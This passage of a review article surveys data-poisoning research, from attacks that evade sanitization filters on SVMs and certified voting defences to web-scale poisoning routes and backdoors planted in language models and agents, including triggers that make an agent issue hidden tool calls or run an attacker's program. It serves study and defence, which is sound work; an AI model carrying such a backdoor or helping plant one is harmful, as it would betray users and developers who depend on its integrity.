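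Steinhardt and colleagues first assumed that the filter knows the true class centres, which no real defender does. They then let it estimate the centres from the poisoned data:

| Data set | Centres | Planted points per 100 clean points | Error before the attack | Highest error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | true | 30 | 1% | 4% |
| Dogs and fish | true | 30 | 1% | 4% |
| IMDB film reviews | true | 3 | 12% | 23% |
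| Digits 1 and 7 | estimated | 30 | 1% | 40% |
| Dogs and fish | estimated | 30 | 1% | 22% |

With the true centres, they could certify that the error would stay below 7% for the digits and 10% for the dogs and fish, even with 30 planted points per 100 clean ones (a contamination rate of 23%). The film reviews were much easier to attack because they have almost 90,000 features, many of them irrelevant, which gives the attacker plenty of room inside the permitted region.

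When the filter has to estimate the centres, an attacker can plant points that move a centre, which shifts the permitted region to include points the filter would otherwise have removed. Kloft and Laskov's attacker had used the same method against anomaly detectors. For the two image data sets, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify the realistic filter at up to five planted points per 100 clean ones.

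The certificates are approximate. They assume that the training data resemble the test data and that the filter does not remove important clean examples. Calculating them also requires a clean data set, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend them for comparing defences at the design stage. The certificates do not guarantee that a deployed system is secure.

### Attacks designed to pass the filters

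A year later, the same three researchers tested attacks designed to evade such filters. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested five automatic filters and found that their new attacks got past them, though none of the earlier attacks they tried did. With three planted points per 100 clean ones, the new attacks raised a linear SVM's error from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam data and from 12% to 29% on the film reviews.

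Attackers can easily fool some filters by clustering their points. One of the five filters removes examples that are far from their fifth-nearest neighbour. If the attacker plants six points in the same place, each has five neighbours at distance zero, so the filter keeps them all. Koh and colleagues proved that clustering need not weaken an attack on a two-class SVM, because an attack with two distinct points can be as effective as one that spreads its points out.

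Another filter trains a classifier on all the data and removes the examples that the classifier fits badly. The attacker can defeat this filter by choosing a bad classifier as the target, then looking for points to plant that fit this classifier well and will lead the SVM to learn it. For filters that measure the distance from a class centre, the attacker searches for the most damaging points within the filter's limits.

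Koh and colleagues also warn against relying on a stronger penalty on large weights. Such a penalty limits each training point's influence and had helped in several earlier SVM experiments. But it can make the attack worse, because the classifier becomes less able to fit the few planted points without changing its answers elsewhere.

These attacks assume an attacker who knows the clean training data, the test data and the defence, which is more than most real attackers would know. A person might also notice something odd in the planted examples, since the attacks only had to get past automatic filters. Still, a filter's success against careless attacks is weak evidence that it would stop a careful attacker. *Witches' Brew* (2020) reports a similar failure with neural networks that classify photographs. Of 500 images that a filter removed as outliers, 248 were poisoned, compared with the 200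 expected from random removal.

### Guarantees from voting

A different kind of defence leaves the planted examples in the training set and limits the effect of each one. In partition aggregation, which Levine and Feizi introduced in 2021, the defender divides the training set into many parts, trains a separate classifier on each, and lets the classifiers vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part regardless of the other examples, so a planted example can change only one vote.

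This gives a guarantee for each prediction. If 700 of 1,000 classifiers vote for ham and 300 for spam, the attacker has to change more than 200 votes to reverse the result, assuming ties count as ham. The guarantee holds however the attacker chooses the planted examples.

Dividing the training messages among several filters that vote also protects against focused attacks, which RONI mostly misses. Suppose an organisation divides 1,000 messages among 50 spam filters, with 20 messages each. Ten attack messages, or about 1% of the total, can change at most ten votes. A legitimate email that at least 35 of the filters would have accepted still gets through, even if the attacker knows every word in it. However, each filter learns from only 20 messages, so it will make more mistakes of its own.

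The size of the parts also limits the contamination rate that voting can withstand. Even when the vote is unanimous, an attacker who controls half the classifiers can force at least a tie. If each classifier has m training examples, the guarantee covers at most about one poisoned example in every 2m. Dividing CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs into 1,000 parts puts 50 in each, so the maximum is 1%. Smaller parts raise this limit but make the classifiers less accurate.

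Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) write in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* that the state-of-the-art certified defence against poisoning is to train classifiers on separate parts of the data and have them vote. They improve this defence's guarantee against label flips by dropping its most pessimistic assumption, that one flipped label can always change a classifier's vote.

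For example, suppose eight of ten classifiers vote for ham and two for spam. The attacker has to change four votes, so the older method guarantees the result against only three flipped labels. If the defender can prove that changing any of the eight votes takes at least 40 flips, the result is safe against 159. Some votes take fewer flips to change than others, and Mohgaonkar and colleagues give an efficient way to find the combination that reverses the result with the fewest flips.

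To calculate how many label flips it takes to change each vote, they use a mathematical link between neural networks and older methods. A neural network with infinitely wide layers, trained with a loss like the hinge loss, behaves like an SVM with a particular kernel. A similar link connects networks trained by regression to kernel regression. Mohgaonkar and colleagues used it to calculate exactly how many label flips change a prediction. Earlier exact methods had worked on only a few hundred training examples.

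On CIFAR-10, ten parts with this extra information withstood up to 26.5% more label flips (median over the test images) than 1,000 parts without it, so a defender can train a hundredth as many classifiers and still get a stronger guarantee. But the exact results apply to infinitely wide networks, which only approximate real ones, and the guarantee doesn't cover changed or added photographs, only changed labels.

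*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends voting to networks of connected items, where changing one item could otherwise affect several parts of the divided data. It puts each label and each connection in exactly one part, so a poisoned connection changes only one vote.

### Guarantees for a single classifier

Voting requires the defender to replace one classifier with many, but the method in *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) leaves the usual training procedure unchanged. At each training step, it calculates a range for the model's parameters that includes every value a permitted attack could have produced. If all the models within the final range give the same answer, no permitted attack can change it. The method also covers attackers who replace a small number of training examples with anything they like.

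The ranges are wider than necessary, and the excess grows with each step. According to Mohgaonkar and colleagues, this type of method can stop proving anything useful after only a few steps, especially with more than two classes.

Sosnin and colleagues, some of whom had also worked on that method, avoid the excess by computing the exact worst case, but they have done this only for small linear models. They suggest using these exact solutions to find where the faster methods lose precision.

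## Do the findings hold for deployed systems and larger models?

Attackers try to corrupt the training data of deployed systems. Google saw at least four large attempts against Gmail's spam filter in the winter of 2017–18, but the spammers submitted false reports in bulk rather than computing examples. Researchers have extended the SVM calculation to neural networks, where it takes far more work and has so far succeeded mainly under favourable conditions. The early focus on the share of the training data an attacker controls has held up least well, because planting a hidden behaviour in a language model seems to take a roughly fixed number of documents, however much other text the model learns from.

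### False reports to Gmail

Gmail's filter learns from users' reports that a message is or isn't spam. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) writes that his team at Google saw some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly report huge amounts of spam as legitimate. At least four of these campaigns took place between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

Gmail's attackers supplied false labels themselves, which is good evidence for the assumption that attackers can reach training data. The Berkeley group had assumed that attackers had less access. They could send mail, but the victim labelled it correctly. Gmail's attackers also wanted spam delivered, so their attack resembles Nelson's pseudospam attack more than the dictionary attack, which blocks legitimate mail.

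The campaigns are not evidence that anyone uses the methods of 2012, because reporting spam as legitimate requires many reports but no knowledge of the classifier and no calculation. Bursztein also gives no figures for how much the campaigns changed the filter's decisions. Gmail combines a reputation system, a large linear classifier, a neural network and other components, so an attacker who skews one of them may not change the final decision. The SpamBayes experiments, by contrast, tested a single classifier on its own.

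He recommends three precautions:

- Limit how much of the training data can come from a small group of users or internet addresses.
- Compare each new classifier with the previous one on the same traffic before switching over.
- Keep a curated set of attacks and normal content that every new classifier must handle correctly.

The curated set works like RONI applied to a whole classifier instead of a single message. Like RONI, it probably misses focused attacks.

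Bursztein also counts "feedback weaponization" as data poisoning. In 2017, for example, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to push CNN's app down the app store rankings. The aim is similar to that of an availability attack. But false ratings are a poisoning attack in the sense used here only if a system trains on them, and a ranking that just averages ratings has no classifier to corrupt.

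### Data collected from the web

Developers train large image and language models on data from millions of websites, far more than anyone could check by hand. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two ways to get malicious examples into such data sets and examined ten popular ones.

The split-view attack exploits data sets that list web addresses instead of storing the content. Each developer downloads the content later, when it may have changed. If a listed site's domain name has expired, an attacker can buy it and put different images at the old addresses. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M this way for about $60. That is about 40,000 of the data set's roughly 400 million captioned images.

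The frontrunning attack targets sites such as Wikipedia, which anyone can edit and which data collectors copy at intervals. An attacker who can predict when collectors will copy a page adds malicious text just before they do. The text stays in the copy even if a moderator removes it from the site minutes later. The group estimates that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text this way.

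Both attacks have fairly simple remedies. A downloader can check that each file still matches the original, and Carlini and colleagues supplied patches that add this check to the most popular download tool. Collectors can copy pages in random order or wait until moderators have corrected them. In 2023 the group knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale data set. Its results concern access to the data, not how much the planted examples would harm a model.

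### Why the SVM calculation does not carry over

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* won the 2022 Test of Time Award from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The award recognises a paper from ten years earlier for its influence on research. The committee considered it one of the earliest and most impactful papers on poisoning, according to AIhub's *#ICML2022 Test of Time award announced* (2022). The paper's method does not work directly on neural networks, which have since become the main target of poisoning research.

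The gradient in the 2012 SVM attack comes from conditions that hold only if the victim has trained the model to the exact minimum of its objective. A neural network's objective usually has many minima, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. The conditions then do not hold, so the calculated effect of a poisoning point on the trained model can be wrong.

Network size is another difficulty, because the general formula for the response, θ′ = −H⁻¹G, contains a matrix H with one row and one column for each parameter. In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) attacked a network with more than 450,000 parameters, which is small by current standards. H for that network has about 200 billion entries and would take up some 800 gigabytes at four bytes each. Approximations, such as the one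 Koh and Liang used for influence functions, avoid storing H, but they still assume that training has reached a minimum.

### Differentiating the training steps

Muñoz-González and colleagues used the training procedure instead of the conditions at the minimum. Gradient descent changes the parameters in small steps, and each step depends smoothly on the attack point, so the attacker can differentiate every step and combine the results.

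For example, take a model with one parameter, w, and two training points, a clean one at 0 and an attack point at x. The victim minimises

½w² + ½(w − x)²

With a step size of 0.1, each training step replaces w with 0.8w + 0.1x. Moving the attack point by one unit therefore changes w by 0.1 in the last step. The same move also changed w by 0.1 in the step before, but the last step shrank that change to 0.08, and the contribution of the step before that has shrunk to 0.064. After T steps the total is

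0.1 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8ᵀ⁻¹) = 0.5 × (1 − 0.8ᵀ)

If the victim trains for a very long time, the total approaches 0.5. The older formula also gives 0.5, since H is 2 and G is −1. If the victim stops after five steps, the correct total is 0.34, so the older formula overestimates the attacker's influence by about half.

Adding up the contributions from the last step to the first requires the parameters at every stage of training, and storing them all would take too much memory for a large network. The attacker instead recovers them by running the training steps backwards, a technique called back-gradient optimisation that came from research on choosing training settings. The attacker can also save time by cutting the simulated training short.

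### What the method achieved

The first tests were small. For spam detection, Muñoz-González and colleagues trained three classifiers on 100 emails each, using 54 features that recorded whether particular words were present. When the attacker controlled 15% of the training data, error rose to as much as 30% for the two linear classifiers and up to 25% for a neural network with ten hidden units. On a set of ransomware and harmless programs, the network was about as vulnerable as the linear classifiers.

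They also tested whether attack points computed for one classifier harm another. Points computed for one linear classifier worked almost as well on the other, and did noticeable but smaller damage to the neural network. The damage was much smaller when points computed for the network were used against the linear classifiers.

The attack was weakest against the larger network, which the group trained on 1,000 images of the digits 1, 5 and 6. Ten attack points hardly changed the network's error. With the same number of points, the attack raised a linear classifier's error from 2% to 4.3%, while random label flips raised it only to 2.1%. The group concluded that deep networks seem more resilient, at least when the attacker controls less than 1% of the data, but it had not tested this systematically.

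A more recent attack was much more effective. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) also differentiates the whole training procedure, and applies the result to a network trained on 40,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Corrupting 1,000 of them, or 2.5%, lowered the network's accuracy from 92.4% to 78%, which is below the 83% that a single-layer network reaches when trained on clean photographs.

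The strongest earlier attack, Gradient Cancelling, lowered accuracy by less than 1% in the same test. It first finds a bad model and then looks for training data that would lead the victim to learn that model, much like Koh and colleagues' attack on data filters. Its inventors had reported a larger drop, but they did not require the poisoned examples to be valid images. The difference illustrates a problem that Biggio, Nelson and Laskov left open in 2012: the most damaging feature values may not correspond to a real object.

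The 2025 attack also needs a trained model that responds smoothly to small changes in the data, so the researchers altered the training procedure to produce one. The 14-point drop shows that computed examples can seriously damage a neural network, but the drop might be smaller for a model trained in the usual way.

### A fixed number of documents

Most poisoning research on language models studies backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as an unusual string of characters. The attacker wants the model to work normally otherwise, so that nobody notices. This goal is closer to that of a focused attack on one email than to the general rise in test error that Biggio, Nelson and Laskov aimed for.

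In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, which tested how many poisoned documents it takes to create a backdoor. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They used 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and three random starting points for each combination, for a total of 72 models.

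Each poisoned document began with a passage of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would produce gibberish whenever it saw the trigger. To detect this, the group measured perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A perplexity of 50 means each token is as uncertain as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger counted as a successful attack.

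The increase was over 200 for every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet this made almost no difference.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the additional training that adapts a finished model to a task. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to answer in German when a question contained the trigger. With 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 training examples, the attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned ones to succeed more than 80% of the time. A formula they fitted to these results implies that going from 1,000 training examples to 100,000 adds only about five to the number of poisoned examples needed. They point out that many other formulas would fit about as well, so this figure is only a rough guide.

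### What this does to the contamination rate

If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents, the contamination rate is a poor measure of the threat. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, a 22-fold difference for the same attack.

An attack at the same poisoning rate can fail on one model and succeed on another. At 0.001% of the tokens, the attacker would have about 70 documents in the smallest model's training text, fewer than the 100 that failed, and about 1,500 in the largest model's, six times as many as needed.

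These are shares of tokens, whereas the rates for SpamBayes and the SVM are shares of examples. This mattered a lot for the dictionary attack, because its messages were hundreds of times longer than ordinary email. It matters less here, because the poisoned documents averaged only 1,680 tokens.

SpamBayes already behaved in a similar way with unfamiliar words. Suppose an attacker sends ten messages that contain two words. One of the words is new to the filter, and the other has appeared in 1% of ham and in no spam. The filter's formula gives these scores after the attack, for mailboxes that are half spam:

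| Word | Mailbox of 1,000 messages | Mailbox of 100,000 messages |
|---|---|---|
| New to the filter | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| In 1% of ham | 0.65 | 0.02 |

Clean mail contains no evidence about the new word, so adding more of it cannot dilute the attack. For the familiar word, the evidence from clean mail in the larger mailbox outweighs ten messages. A rare trigger is like the new word because it hardly ever occurs in ordinary text. This may partly explain why the number of poisoned documents matters so much for backdoors, although a language model is far more complicated than a table of word scores.

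### When the share still matters

An attacker who wants a language model to get worse at everything has to compete with all the clean text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied this case. They corrupted different fractions of the training text, trained a clean model for comparison, and measured how much the poisoning raised perplexity on clean text. The relative increase followed an approximate power law:

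Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

Here ε is the poisoned fraction, and C and a are constants that depend on the model and how long it has trained. For a given model, a fixed number of poisoned documents would therefore do less general damage as the clean data grew.

The simplest theory predicts that the exponent a is 2, so halving the poisoned fraction would cut the damage to a quarter. In this theory, poisoning a small fraction ε of the training data moves the parameters by a distance proportional to ε. The clean model is at a minimum of its loss, where the curve is flat, so the loss rises with the square of that distance. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, which Halder and colleagues attribute to rare training examples with unusually large influence. They prove that such examples can produce fractional exponents in a simplified linear model, but this explanation remains a hypothesis for real language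 models.

These experiments most closely match the aim of the 2012 work, but they used larger poisoned fractions than backdoor studies do, and the plotted results are for random corruption. An attacker who computed the most damaging text might do more harm by poisoning the same fraction of the data.

### How far the count of 250 generalises

Later experiments support the claim that the number of poisoned examples matters, but not the figure of 250. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, in which the backdoor made an AI agent issue a hidden call to a software tool. The attack failed in every run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples and succeeded often only from about 1,000. Even when poisoned examples made up 49% of the training set, 750 was still close to the minimum needed for the attack to work. Near that minimum, success depended on the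 random starting point.

That is more than ten times as many as the 50 to 90 examples that GPT-3.5-turbo needed to switch to German, but the behaviour, the model and the training settings all differed. Settings alone can matter a lot. When Souly and colleagues varied how strongly each example changes GPT-3.5-turbo, the number needed ranged from 20 to 90.

It is less clear whether a backdoor survives the rest of a model's training. After the initial training, or pretraining, developers normally train the model further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues found that 100 corrective examples cut the success rate of the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and similar training almost removed it from another model. But these examples targeted the planted behaviour directly by pairing German questions with English answers. A developer who did not know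 about the backdoor might not think to include them.

Other studies found that backdoors can persist. In an earlier experiment with 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect after further training, according to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026). The exception was a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests.

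Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour, in which an agent runs the attacker's program on the user's computer. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text and then trained the models further on clean data. They counted an attack as successful if the agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts:

| Model size (parameters) | Trigger that occurs naturally on the target's computers | Rare string as trigger |
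|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Larger models were more vulnerable, which agrees with the warning from Souly and colleagues that scale does not protect against poisoning. But the attacker needed far more text. 0.1% of the 100 billion training tokens is 100 million tokens, about 240 times as many as in the 250 documents. The largest model still sometimes responded to the trigger when the share was 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens. All three models trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned tokens from the effect of their share of the training data.

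Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours, and their pretraining experiments used models of up to 13 billion parameters. Within that range, the evidence supports a roughly constant number of poisoned samples for a given behaviour and training method.

### Could an attacker place 250 documents?

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates how much effort an attacker would need to poison training text by posting comments on other people's websites. Many collections of training text draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and filter out low-quality pages. A planted comment has an estimated 0.13% chance of reaching the final training text, so getting 250 poisoned pages into it would take about 190,000 attempts. The study itself gives a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages, which allows for a lower chance of success, and describes this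 as feasible with automated commenting.

The estimate combines measurements of the separate stages and does not describe an actual attack on a deployed model. It may also overstate the attacker's chances, because a planted comment shares its page with text the attacker did not write, whereas Souly and colleagues controlled all of each poisoned document. Planting comments on 250 pages may therefore have less effect than their 250 documents did.
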